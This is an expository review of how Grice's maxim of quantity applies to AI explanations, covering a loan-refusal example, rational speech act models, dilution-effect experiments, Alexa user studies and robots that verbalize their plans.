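# The maxim of quantity in AI explanations: short first answers and the questions that draw out more

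## Grice's maxim and explanation as conversation

The British philosopher Paul Grice set out the maxim of quantity in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Under this maxim, a speaker should give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, have borrowed the rule to help decide how many of a model's inputs an explanation should mention. A model may take dozens or thousands of inputs, and many of them will have had some influence on any one result.

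Suppose Nadia applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank's scoring model adds up points for forty inputs, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 600. Nadia gets 570, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why. The bank could tell her only that her debts are too high for her income. It could add three more reasons, which are a late card payment last spring, a job she has held for only eight months, and a short credit history. Or it could give her the whole model, with the points for each input.

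Researchers call the bank the explainer and Nadia the explainee. Her mental model is her picture of how the scoring works, which she will use to predict what happens if she applies again. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers how the system works. All three answers are sound, but they differ in completeness. If the bank blamed her postcode, the answer would be unsound however long it was, because the scoring system ignores postcodes.

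The four reasons probably come from a feature importance method, which assigns a number to how much each input contributed to one prediction. Suppose the average applicant scores 630. Compared with that average, Nadia loses 40 points for her debts, 25 for the late payment, 10 for the new job and 5 for the short history, while the other thirty-six inputs together add 20. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the outcome. For example, with $4,000 less debt, Nadia would have gained 30 points and got the loan.

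Her question is also implicitly contrastive, which means it has the form "why this rather than that?" She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, or why it refused her rather than her brother, who was approved for a car loan with the same debts and income. The debts can't explain why she was refused and he wasn't, since both have them, but the late payment might.

### What a listener reads into an omission

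Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that talk is usually a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what the exchange calls for at that stage, given its "accepted purpose or direction". He divides the maxims that fall under this principle into four groups. Under quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack the evidence for. Under relation, they should be relevant, and under manner, they should be clear, orderly and brief. Quantity concerns the amount of information and has two maxims. The first is "Make your contribution as informative as is required ...", and the second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." For example, a mechanic repairing a car who needs four screws at some point expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six.

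Because listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, they draw conclusions from how much the speaker said, beyond the literal words. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing more. The reader reasons that the teacher must know more, since the student is his pupil, and must know that the reader wants more. The teacher bothered to write, so he isn't refusing to help. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not put it on paper.

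A short answer may only mean that the speaker knows no more. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the first speaker needs, so he naturally infers that the second doesn't know the town and is saying only what he has evidence for. How a listener interprets an omission therefore depends on what they believe about the speaker. The bank knows its own model. If it gives Nadia's debts as the only reason and she assumes it is cooperating, she will conclude that the debts settled the matter and that the late payment made no difference. She will be wrong, although the bank told her nothing false. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

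Speakers can easily cancel an implicature by adding a clause. The bank could have told Nadia, "mainly your debts, though three smaller things also counted." It would still have named just one reason, but she would have known that there were others to ask about.

Grice called the second half of his maxim of quantity, the rule against saying too much, "disputable". One might say that too much information merely wastes time and breaks no rule of cooperation. He replies that the excess may confuse listeners by raising side issues, and that they may go wrong by supposing the extra detail must have some point. But he also suggests that the rule may be unnecessary, since speakers already have to be relevant. He later gives the example of a man who, when asked whether a thing is so, answers that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such. The listener starts to wonder whether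 the matter is in dispute. Grice thinks the maxim of relation could arguably explain even this effect without a rule against saying too much.

This doubt matters a good deal for AI explanations. If the second half of the maxim is a separate rule, giving four reasons is worse than giving one whenever one would do. If relevance already covers it, the objection to giving Nadia the whole model is that most of it is irrelevant to her question, and a long answer made up entirely of relevant parts breaks no rule.

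Near the end of the paper, Grice notes that "information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" how the recipient will use it. He suggests that the speaker should then include a detail if it would let the hearer answer many different further questions without asking. A bank could reasonably use this test to choose a single reason to give.

### From finding causes to telling someone

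In 1990, the social psychologist Denis Hilton extended Grice's account of conversation to explanations. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) restated the argument and used it to organize a scattered experimental literature.

The argument begins with the difference between finding causes and explaining. Finding causes yields far too many of them. A train that crashed would not have crashed if it had been going slower, or carrying less, or if the rail had not been bent, and an investigator could extend the list indefinitely. An explanation, unlike a perception or an attribution, is given to someone.

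What counts as an answer depends on what the listener doesn't know. On Hilton's 1990 account, an explanation resolves a puzzle in the listener's mind by "closing a gap in his or her knowledge". The gap depends on a comparison, because every why-question carries an unspoken "rather than". If the listener has nothing special in mind, the comparison is with what normally happens. People explain a train derailment by the bent rail, for example, because trains travel at the same speed with the same load every day. A different comparison changes the answer. If the question is why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than win by conventional means, the usual justification is the number of lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 it had no nuclear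 retaliation to fear from Japan's allies.

Explaining something to someone fills a gap in their knowledge, which makes it a cooperative exchange, so the rules for such exchanges apply. For Hilton, a good explanation satisfies Grice's maxims by being probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

The step about the gap matters most for the bank. The list of points that Nadia lost is a diagnosis, and it would be the same whether she, a regulator or the model's programmer had asked. To decide what to tell her, the bank also needs some idea of what she already believes, and a refusal letter is usually a poor way to find out.

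An explainer shouldn't always leave out what the explainee already knows, because the explainee may know a fact without knowing that it was a cause. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a man who asks why a house burned down. He knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know which of these causes fires. If the roof was to blame, "it had a thatched roof" is the best answer available, even though he already knew that fact. Similarly, Nadia knows she paid late but doesn't know that it counted.

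Hilton's work reached AI research largely through Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The review first circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. He complained that people who built explanation systems relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, had roughly checked this against the reading list of a workshop in the field. Of seventeen papers on the topic, eleven cited no social-science research on how people explain, and one built its method on such research. Miller and his colleagues call the scan illustrative, and the sample is small.

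*The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) identifies 78 papers since 1990 that apply Grice's maxims to language technology, including one on a 1999 system that applied the maxim of quantity to descriptions of plans. Miller notes that BLAH, an early explanation program, also drew on Grice. Miller's own contribution was to add the psychology needed to turn the maxims into a usable system. People ask contrastive questions, expect one or two selected causes and hardly ever a complete account, and treat an explanation as part of an exchange. He holds that the maxims apply to charts as well as to sentences. He warns that a long causal chain can dilute the part that answers the question, and that a system that explains every decision, whether or not users ask, will become a distraction as they learn how it behaves.

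Miller also saw that selection creates a need for dialogue. He asks what a system should do if the explainee does not accept the explanation it selected. He cites research by Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar in which most of the statements people made while explaining backed up a claim. Nadia may well reply "what late payment?", and she would then need evidence of the late payment rather than a list of further causes.

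Some summaries of the maxim of quantity leave out half of it. Hilton's one-line version includes only the first half, that an utterance should be informative, while Miller and colleagues give only the second, "only say as much as is necessary". Miller's longer review uses the same shorthand before giving both halves. A designer who relied on Miller's shorthand would be following the half that Grice doubted, without the half under which a one-reason answer might give too little information.

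### Brevity as a cost

Cognitive scientists have since turned the Gricean picture into equations. In the rational speech act framework, which Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review, a speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally, works out what that listener would believe after each possible utterance, and chooses accordingly. The speaker's utility is commonly written as:

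U(u; s) = log P(s | u) − C(u)

Here s is the true state and u is the utterance. P(s | u) is the probability the literal listener assigns to s after hearing u, and C(u) is the effort the utterance takes. The first term rewards informing the listener and the second penalises effort. The speaker picks u with probability proportional to exp(αU), so a speaker with a larger α picks the best option more reliably.

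In an example with made-up numbers, Nadia knows that four things in her file could have counted against her and that at least one did, but not which. That leaves fifteen possible combinations, which she considers equally likely. In fact, all four counted. "Your debts counted" is true in eight of the combinations, so after hearing it she gives the true one a probability of one in eight. Listing all four reasons would leave only the true combination, as would showing her the whole model. The example assumes that every reason or input takes the same effort to state and understand.

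| Answer | Probability Nadia gives the truth | Natural log | Utility at cost 0.5 per item | Utility at cost 1 per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reason | 1/8 | −2.08 | −2.58 | −3.08 |
| Four reasons | 1 | 0 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Whole model, forty inputs | 1 | 0 | −20.00 | −40.00 |

The whole model scores much worse either way, since the other thirty-six inputs add to the penalty without helping to answer her question. Four reasons score higher than one if the penalty per item is below about 0.69, and lower if it is above that. So the formula doesn't always favour the shortest answer.

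The formula reproduces the implicature. With α at 1 and a cost of 0.5 per item, a bank that follows it will give the single reason about 36 per cent of the time when all four things counted, and almost always when only the debts did. Suppose Nadia had thought those two stories equally likely. On hearing only about her debts, she should now put roughly 74 per cent on the debts-only story, which is wrong. At a cost of 1 per item, her figure falls to 58 per cent, because she knows that a bank so short of room would often have left out the other reasons even if they counted, which makes the omission weaker evidence that they didn't.

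Harding and colleagues change the first term. They measure an explanation by how well the listener can act on it, then subtract the cost. If Nadia wants to know what to fix before she applies again, and paying off $4,000 is enough, then "your debts" is as useful to her as all four reasons, and even a slight extra cost for the longer answer makes the short one better. If paying off the debt would still leave her at 595, acting on the short answer would lead to a second refusal. Their own example is a man whose milk has gone missing and who wants to confront whoever drank it. Two of his housemates drank it, so naming only one is shorter but leaves him less able to confront everyone responsible.

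For this reason they object to an influential definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which requires an explanation to be minimal. On the account they defend, brevity is a by-product of limiting the listener's effort, and length is only a rough guide to that effort, since a short answer can be obscure. Their view is close to Grice's suspicion that speakers need no separate rule against saying too much. They support their account with worked cases and published findings about which causes people choose to cite. Only experiments can settle how much effort a fifth or sixth reason adds for a loan applicant.

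For AI systems, this leads to two claims, both of which researchers have tested on real users. The first is that a short initial explanation, given before anyone asks for more, serves people better than a full one. The second is that follow-up questions recover what the initial explanation leaves out. Designers support these questions with progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and then adds detail in steps or on request, and with conversational explainers, which answer typed or spoken questions about a model's behaviour. The second claim depends partly on which types of question a system can handle (why, why not, what if, how certain). It also depends on people asking, and if Nadia believes her debts were the only factor, she has no obvious reason to ask about others.

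## How people fit explanations to a listener, and what extra detail does

If Hilton is right, someone who explains an event should mention whichever cause the listener doesn't yet know. Slugoski and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, tested this with a school fight. Participants read a police report about George, whom the police had charged with assault, and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained why George had attacked the other person to a researcher posing as another participant. According to Miller, some speakers believed that this listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about the circumstances, and some that the listener knew neither.

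Speakers named the cause that would be news to the listener. If the listener knew about George, they brought up the circumstances, and vice versa. Everything in the report was news to a listener who knew neither, so the rule doesn't determine which cause speakers would name. Miller adds that speakers tended to pick a single, unusual cause.

A second experiment repeated the result and showed that speakers change their explanation of an event to suit what the enquirer knows. Slugoski and colleagues also measured self-monitoring, or how closely people watch and adjust the impression they make on others. Earlier work had suggested that high self-monitors would tailor their explanations more. They didn't, and if anything they tailored less, so fitting an explanation to a listener doesn't seem to require special social skill.

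People also adapt their explanations to much slighter clues about a listener. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students gave causes that matched what they thought the researcher was interested in.

Both studies examined only the speaker, and neither tested whether a listener understood George's behaviour better after a tailored explanation. Slugoski's speakers also had an advantage over a bank writing to Nadia, because the researchers had told them what the listener knew.

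### Irrelevant facts about a student

An explainer who can't tell what the listener knows may be tempted to include everything. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, studied one problem this can cause. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade point average of a student, Robert, and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the Berkeley average, if they felt they had no useful information. Some read only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of students had rated each extra fact worthless for predicting grades.

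Two other groups read extra facts that were relevant to grades. For the Robert who studied 31 hours, one group read that he found his courses extremely interesting, and the other read that he found them boring. Half of all participants also expected a taped interview afterwards about how they had used the information. The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0.

| What participants read | No interview expected | Interview expected |
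|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Psychologists call the drop from the first row to the second the dilution effect. People who didn't expect an interview guessed about 3.6 for the hard-working Robert when they knew only his hours, and about 3.3 when they had also read that he was cheerful and played tennis. Those who expected an interview guessed close to 3.0. The same pattern appeared when participants judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

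In the last row, more facts pointing the same way pushed predictions slightly further from the middle, although for people who expected no interview the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A longer message did no harm as long as the additions were relevant, which fits Grice's suspicion that the maxim of relation already covers most of what is wrong with saying too much. If the result carries over to loans, telling Nadia about her late payment as well as her debts shouldn't make the debts seem less serious, but a line about her phone contract might.

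Before predicting, participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, and those who expected an interview worked hard to find a use for the irrelevant facts. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that someone who played sports must have plenty of energy, which would help. Thinking harder about the evidence made the problem worse. This is a concern for AI explanations, because a loan officer who has to defend a decision will study every line.

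### Whether people assume the facts were chosen for a reason

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, who reported the effect in 1981, attributed it to similarity. On their account, people predict low grades for a student who hardly studies because he resembles their picture of a failing student. Playing tennis and being cheerful aren't part of that picture, so each detail weakens the resemblance.

Grice's maxims suggest a different explanation. When a researcher gives readers a short description of a person and asks for a prediction, they assume that everything in it is relevant to the answer. Miller reports that in a 1996 follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told one group that the facts had been chosen at random from the person's history, and the dilution effect disappeared.

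This control separates the two accounts because it changes only the reader's belief about why Robert's tennis was mentioned. He resembles a failing student just as little whether a researcher or a lottery chose that detail. If believing that a lottery chose it is enough to remove the effect, then people were treating what they had been told as something the speaker meant them to use.

Two other experiments suggest the same thing. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, warned half of their participants that some of the information in a sales scenario might not be relevant. This warning called the usual rules of conversation into question, and the participants who received it showed no dilution. In *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, 44 German students relied more on uninformative personal details when a psychologist had supposedly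 written them than when a computer had supposedly drawn them at random.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, disputed the conversational account. His reanalysis of the sales data found at best weak support for it, and his own experiment with 224 people found none. In that experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure showed the dilution effect. A meta-analysis of the available studies suggested that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms apply. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original interpretation.

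In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tested whether dilution would still appear if witnesses, rather than the experimenter, supplied the facts. Participants read about a killing in Paris and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty before and after hearing more evidence. In one condition, a reliable witness testified that the defendant had threatened the victim, and average belief in his guilt rose from 59 to 66 per cent. In another, an unreliable witness added that he took long strides and wore bright clothes, and belief went from 63 to 61 per cent. So dilution still appeared. But someone had chosen which testimony to put in the summary, and a reader could reasonably wonder why it included the bright clothes. The unreliable witness may also have cast doubt on the whole case. In a second study, the irrelevant testimony caused dilution only when it came from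 the unreliable witness.

The basic effect is also in some doubt. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) registered their plan in advance, repeated the grade task with 796 people, and found no dilution (*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*). Tetlock and Boettger had only ten people in each of their sixteen conditions, so the later result deserves more weight for grades. But *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies, with 2,585 people in total, in which irrelevant details made judgments of both good and bad characters less extreme.

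A designer therefore can't assume that a pointless line in an explanation will weaken the main reason, but it might, and the reader loses nothing if the line is left out.

### The appetite for detail

In experiments, people often say they prefer longer explanations. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such studies. Zemla and colleagues had people rate real explanations, many from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and found that longer ones with more causal mechanisms scored higher. Lim and Oppenheimer described events using either one relevant detail or three. People were more satisfied with complex explanations in both cases, especially when the event was complex. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred detailed explanations even when the details had nothing to do with the cause. Readers may therefore like the same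 details that, on the dilution account, distort their judgment.

The best-known evidence that people prefer simple explanations comes from Tania Lombrozo's experiments with invented alien diseases. Participants preferred to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease rather than two. Information about how common the diseases were weakened this preference, but the two-disease explanation had to be considerably more likely before people chose it. Participants were choosing between explanations of which at most one could be true, whereas Nadia's four reasons are all true. Their preference for simple hypotheses is therefore little evidence of how much of a true account people want to hear.

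Blom and colleagues then tested explanations from a computer system that uses formal logic to reach conclusions such as that a ship is fishing illegally or that fog is likely. Because the system's full chain of reasoning is hard to follow, they wrote three rules for shortening it. The first removes repetition and trivial logical steps, the second removes the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, and the third removes background knowledge. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six pairs of explanations, a shorter version beside a longer one, and rated both on a seven-point scale for whether they were understandable, sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

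The longer version usually scored higher, but the longest of all brought no further benefit. When participants compared the full reasoning with a version that left out only the trivial steps, 65 per cent said the full one contained no additional helpful information. Some background knowledge was also unwelcome, such as the statement in the longer heatwave explanation that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which participants regarded as common sense. The connecting rules were more useful, and one participant found the facts about fog disjointed without them. One of five defence experts who also took part valued a definition of illegal fishing, because legally the offence need not involve any fish.

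Every line in these explanations played a part in the system's reasoning, so whether the system used a detail is a poor guide to whether it is relevant to the reader. A bank that listed every input that affected Nadia's score, however slightly, would repeat the mistake in the heatwave explanation.

### How people notice a gap

A short first answer depends on listeners noticing that something is missing. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, asked 51 people to imagine they were teachers rating students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo. In a one-step explanation, releasing a valve might cause the Zindo to narrow an aperture. A two-step explanation would add the step in between, so that releasing the valve causes the Zindo to engage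 a pump, and engaging the pump causes it to narrow the aperture.

One-step explanations averaged 2.71 for completeness and two-step chains 3.56. This surprised the researchers, whose theory was that people judge an explanation complete if they can picture it as a single sequence of events, which should be as easy with one step as with two. Explanations that named two separate causes of the same event averaged 3.02, well below the chains and not statistically reliably above the one-step explanations. In a second experiment without one-step explanations, 50 people again rated chains as more complete than separate causes, at 3.26 against 2.83.

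So a step showing how the first cause worked may make an explanation feel more complete than a second cause would. Suppose the bank tells Nadia that her debts took 40 points off her score, which left her below the 600 she needed. She may find this more complete than a list of her debts and her late payment, although the list covers more of what went wrong. People in the experiment couldn't know whether a Zindo had other reasons to narrow its aperture, but they still gave firm ratings. They were judging the explanation's structure, and when the steps connect neatly, people can fail to notice that something is missing.

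People dislike explanations that seem incomplete. In the ratings that Zemla's group collected, perceived incompleteness correlated with perceived quality at −0.65.

### Talking to a machine

In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) looked at whether people expect Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to follow Grice's maxims. In autumn 2019, 23 regular users made requests to Alexa at an Amazon laboratory in Seattle, rated its replies from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. The researchers, who were studying their own company's product, then reviewed 2,279 exchanges and marked those in which Alexa might have broken a maxim.

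They marked 135 exchanges as violating the maxim of quantity. Users had given these exchanges an average rating of 4.15, so most of the violations hardly bothered them. When users did complain about quantity, they had received too little information. One user asked about different kinds of bananas, heard only about red ones, and rated the answer 2 because she had wanted to hear about three or four kinds. Another heard the whole first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on astronomy and rated it 5. A third got a list of restaurants in Paris, with their distances from Seattle to a tenth of a mile, and rated it 4.

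The finding depends partly on how the researchers sorted the complaints. One user said that a list of finance apps was "a lot, and a little quick", and the researchers counted this under manner. Another asked about the weather, got an unrequested tip about Alexa's other skills, and said, "I don't always love the extra tips". The researchers treated this complaint as evidence for a new maxim, under which people take priority over machines in conversation. Both users had arguably heard more than they wanted. Users rated irrelevance most harshly, with an average of 2.86 across the 471 exchanges marked for it.

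People seem to bring conversational expectations to machines, but to tolerate longer answers from them. Panfili and colleagues suggest that users see Alexa as a window onto the internet and so expect more from it than a person could supply. Their study took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and its users were asking a voice assistant for facts, not for reasons behind a decision. The German students' tendency to discount details drawn by a computer is weaker evidence about machines than it may seem, because the computer had supposedly chosen those details at random. The details in a credit model's explanation are selected, and Nadia has good reason to read them that way.

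A listener might even draw stronger conclusions from a machine than from a person. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people heard about a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They later remembered false assumptions built into the account as facts, but only if the bystander had given it. A listener who thinks software has no side to take may trust it in the same way. One Alexa user asked three times who held the Seattle Mariners' home run record and never got an answer. She would probably have concluded that a person who didn't answer didn't know, but with Alexa she began to think that "maybe that stat's not out there in the universe".

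People's liking for an answer is also a poor sign that they understood it. The Alexa researchers found only seven exchanges that might have broken the maxim of quality, and users gave these the highest average rating of any group, 4.71. One answer, rated 5, was that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours away by car. Seven answers are too few to show that people prefer false ones, but the errors plainly did not show up in the ratings. Blom and colleagues asked participants whether they understood why the system had made its prediction, and acknowledge that they measured preferences rather than whether the explanations helped anyone decide. A direct test would be to have people predict what the system will do next, then compare their accuracy with how much they liked the explanation.

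## Three robots that describe their work: the maxim as an algorithm

*Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, 2020) came close to such a test by comparing what people remembered of an explanation with how much they liked it. It also turned the maxim of quantity into an algorithm. Three Pepper robots, which are talking humanoids, stand around a table with a red glass, a green cup and a yellow duck on a grid of nine numbered cells. No robot can reach every cell, so they have to pass objects along. As they work, they announce their next moves to bystanders, such as a supervisor who needs to know that they are following the plan.

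### From plan to speech

Every move has four parts: the robot, the object, the cell the object leaves and the cell it goes to. Sometimes two robots could make the same move, so the team first assigns the moves using a policy, such as sharing the work evenly. The algorithm then groups the moves into as few statements as possible. Consecutive moves can share a statement if the same robot makes all of them or if they all involve the same object. Singh and colleagues capped each statement at four moves to avoid overloading the listener. Within a statement, the speaker mentions whatever is new and can leave out whatever has stayed the same.

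Their example has five moves:

| Move | Robot | Object | From | To | Same as the move before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | duck | 2 | 3 | |
| 2 | B | duck | 3 | 6 | object |
| 3 | C | cup | 4 | 1 | neither robot nor object |
| 4 | A | cup | 1 | 2 | object |
| 5 | A | cup | 2 | 5 | robot and object |

Move 3 introduces a new robot and a new object, so it can't share a statement with move 2. Moves 1 and 2 involve the duck and moves 3 to 5 involve the cup, so two statements are enough. Robot A could say, "I'll move the yellow duck from 2 to 3, then robot B can move it to 6." Robot C could then say, "I'll move the green cup from 4 to 1, then robot A can move it to 2 and on to 5." Five moves with four parts each make twenty facts, and these statements include thirteen of them. The other seven are repetitions, such as the starting cell of move 2, which is where move 1 ended.

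"New" here means new since the previous move. The algorithm keeps no record of what the bystander knows, whereas Hilton held that the gap in the listener's knowledge determines what to say. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) had a robot estimate what the listener believes and choose the steps of its plan that would correct those beliefs most. If one of their simulated warehouse robots described its plan in order, it would start with "I will navigate to the central corridor." With their method, it starts with "I will grab a red circle", which reveals far more about its goal. People worked out the goal much sooner than when they heard the plan in order. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a kitchen robot that uses a language model to trim an explanation according to what the user may already know, although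 the evaluation used synthetic data.

### What people remembered and what they liked

Singh and colleagues tested their algorithm with three videos of the robots carrying out the same seven-move plan. In one, the robots announced the moves in groups chosen by the algorithm. In another, they announced each move separately. In the third, a robot announced a random number of upcoming moves, from one to four, before the team made them.

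Twenty-five people watched all three videos, in one of three orders. After each video they rated the robots from 1 to 5 on eight scales, such as machinelike to humanlike and inefficient to efficient. After the first video only, they also wrote down the plan from memory. They earned a point for each correct move, robot and object, up to 21, and lost two points whenever they put moves in the wrong order. Their score was the total divided by 21. At the end, everyone ranked the videos.

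| | Grouped by the algorithm | One move at a time | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested on memory | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Average memory score | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| People who scored zero | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| People with full marks | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.08 | 2.40 | 1.52 |

People liked the random video best, and the difference in rankings was statistically significant. They also seemed to remember least from it, but with so few people per video the differences in memory could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Ratings on the eight scales did not differ significantly. Two participants commented that the robots seemed to really interact only in the random video and to follow a script in the others. Many people who saw the algorithm's video first recalled, without being asked, which robot had instructed which, but none of those who saw the random video first did.

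Singh and colleagues conclude that following the maxim seems to help people understand, and they call for more research. Their data offer little support for the maxim itself. When the robots announced every move separately, using seven statements where three would do, people remembered almost as much as when the robots followed the maxim, scoring about 12 points out of 21 compared with 13. The low scores came from random grouping, which sometimes combined moves by different robots. This suggests the problem was where the robots paused rather than how much they said. To keep the comparison even, the robots in all three videos named every robot, object and cell, so the study never tested dropping unchanged information, the part of the algorithm closest to Grice's rule.

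The plan itself adds another difficulty. Robot A moves the red object twice, robot B moves the yellow one out of the way and then the red one twice, and robot C moves the red one twice. The grouping rule allows three different ways to cover these moves with three statements. In the video, each statement covered a single robot's moves, so any benefit might have come from hearing about one robot at a time. The videos also showed the moves, and there was no silent version for comparison, so nobody can tell how much people learned from the speech. Viewers did not have to predict any moves and could not ask about them.

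### Two readings of "no more than is required"

A programmer applying the second half of Grice's maxim has to decide how strictly to take it. Dale and Reiter (1996), in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, worked this out for the small task of choosing words to pick out one object among several.

Suppose a robot wants a tall, red, striped cup from a table that holds six other cups. Two of the others are short, blue and striped, two are tall, blue and plain, one is short, red and striped, and one is tall, red and plain. A simple method that Dale proposed in 1989 picks the property that rules out the most alternatives, then repeats until only one object is left. "Red" rules out four cups, while "tall" and "striped" rule out three each, so the method starts with "red". It then needs both other words to exclude the last two cups, so it produces "the tall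 red striped cup", although "the tall striped cup" would have been enough.

Reiter had pointed out in 1990 that the method can miss the shortest description in this way. He also showed that finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of properties grows. A program can check every combination when there are three properties, but thirty properties have more than a billion combinations.

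Dale and Reiter therefore distinguish two rules. The first forbids any unnecessary word. A program has to enforce it as an extra constraint, which may take much more computing time. The second only tells speakers not to make a special effort to include details that the listener doesn't need. A program follows it without any extra work if it goes through a list of goals and adds words only to meet one of them. Dale and Reiter prefer the second rule, partly because people don't seem to produce the shortest possible descriptions.

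Their looser rule allows words that serve some other purpose. Someone who says "sit by the newly-painted table" is probably warning the listener not to touch it, even if there is only one table in the room. By the same reasoning, a bank could tell Nadia about her late payment, even if her debts alone would explain the refusal, because she can avoid paying late again. Dale and Reiter argue that listeners won't draw wrong conclusions as long as everything in the message is there for a reason. Their argument addresses the risk of saying too much, but not the risk that a listener who hears one reason will assume there were no others.

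Singh's team could require the fewest possible statements because their problem is much easier. The moves come in a fixed order and a statement covers at most four of them, so a five-move plan has only fourteen possible groups to check. In the duck and cup example, nine of these satisfy the rule.

### A robot that takes requests

CoBot, a service robot at Carnegie Mellon University, carries objects and escorts visitors around office buildings. Unlike the robots at the table, it can change its account of what it did when someone asks. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, gave its route descriptions three settings:

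| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Abstraction: the vocabulary | map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
| Locality: the part of the route | all of it; one building or floor; the area around one place |
| Specificity: the amount of detail | start, finish and totals; the same for each floor; every stretch of the route |

Together these give 36 ways to describe one trip. When CoBot travels from office 3201 to office 7416, a researcher who wants full detail hears about each corridor, the elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. Someone who only wants a summary of the 7th floor hears, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Across 24 test routes, the most detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the briefest between 10 and 18.

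People don't naturally ask for "high specificity", so CoBot needs a way to interpret ordinary requests. In *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, Veloso (2017) presented the group's solution, which Perera and colleagues had developed in 2016. They asked 100 people online to imagine that the robot had just reached their office. Each person wrote a request for one kind of account, saw a sample answer, and then wrote a request for the opposite kind. Each person did this twelve times, for a total of 2,400 requests, and the instructions never mentioned the three settings. The researchers used the requests to train a program to recognise which setting a person wanted to change, and in which direction. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among the six possibilities.

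A follow-up request changes one setting and keeps the others the same. In the group's demonstration, a user asks CoBot exactly how it got there, and it describes each stretch of the route and gives its time. The user then asks only about the open area, so CoBot narrows the locality to that area. When the user asks it to rephrase this in terms of what it computed, CoBot switches to coordinates but still describes only the open area.

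Seven people then tried the system in person, in 84 exchanges. The program interpreted 46 of their requests as intended. Users said the new account matched what they expected in 40 exchanges and almost matched in 12. Perera and colleagues report a success rate of 64 per cent, but this includes eight exchanges in which the program identified the right setting and the user still said the account didn't match. By the users' ratings, the rate is 48 per cent, or 62 per cent if near matches count. A wrong answer does less harm here than in a letter, because the user can ask again. But the researchers had explained the settings to these seven people and told them which change to request, so the study can't show whether people would ask for more detail on their own.

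All 36 accounts also describe what happened without explaining it. Selvaraj (2017) draws this distinction in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*. A robot that says it came by Fifth Avenue describes its route. It explains the route only if it adds that this was the shortest way. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. With their settings, the worker could get the time for every corridor but would have to work out from those times why the robot was late.

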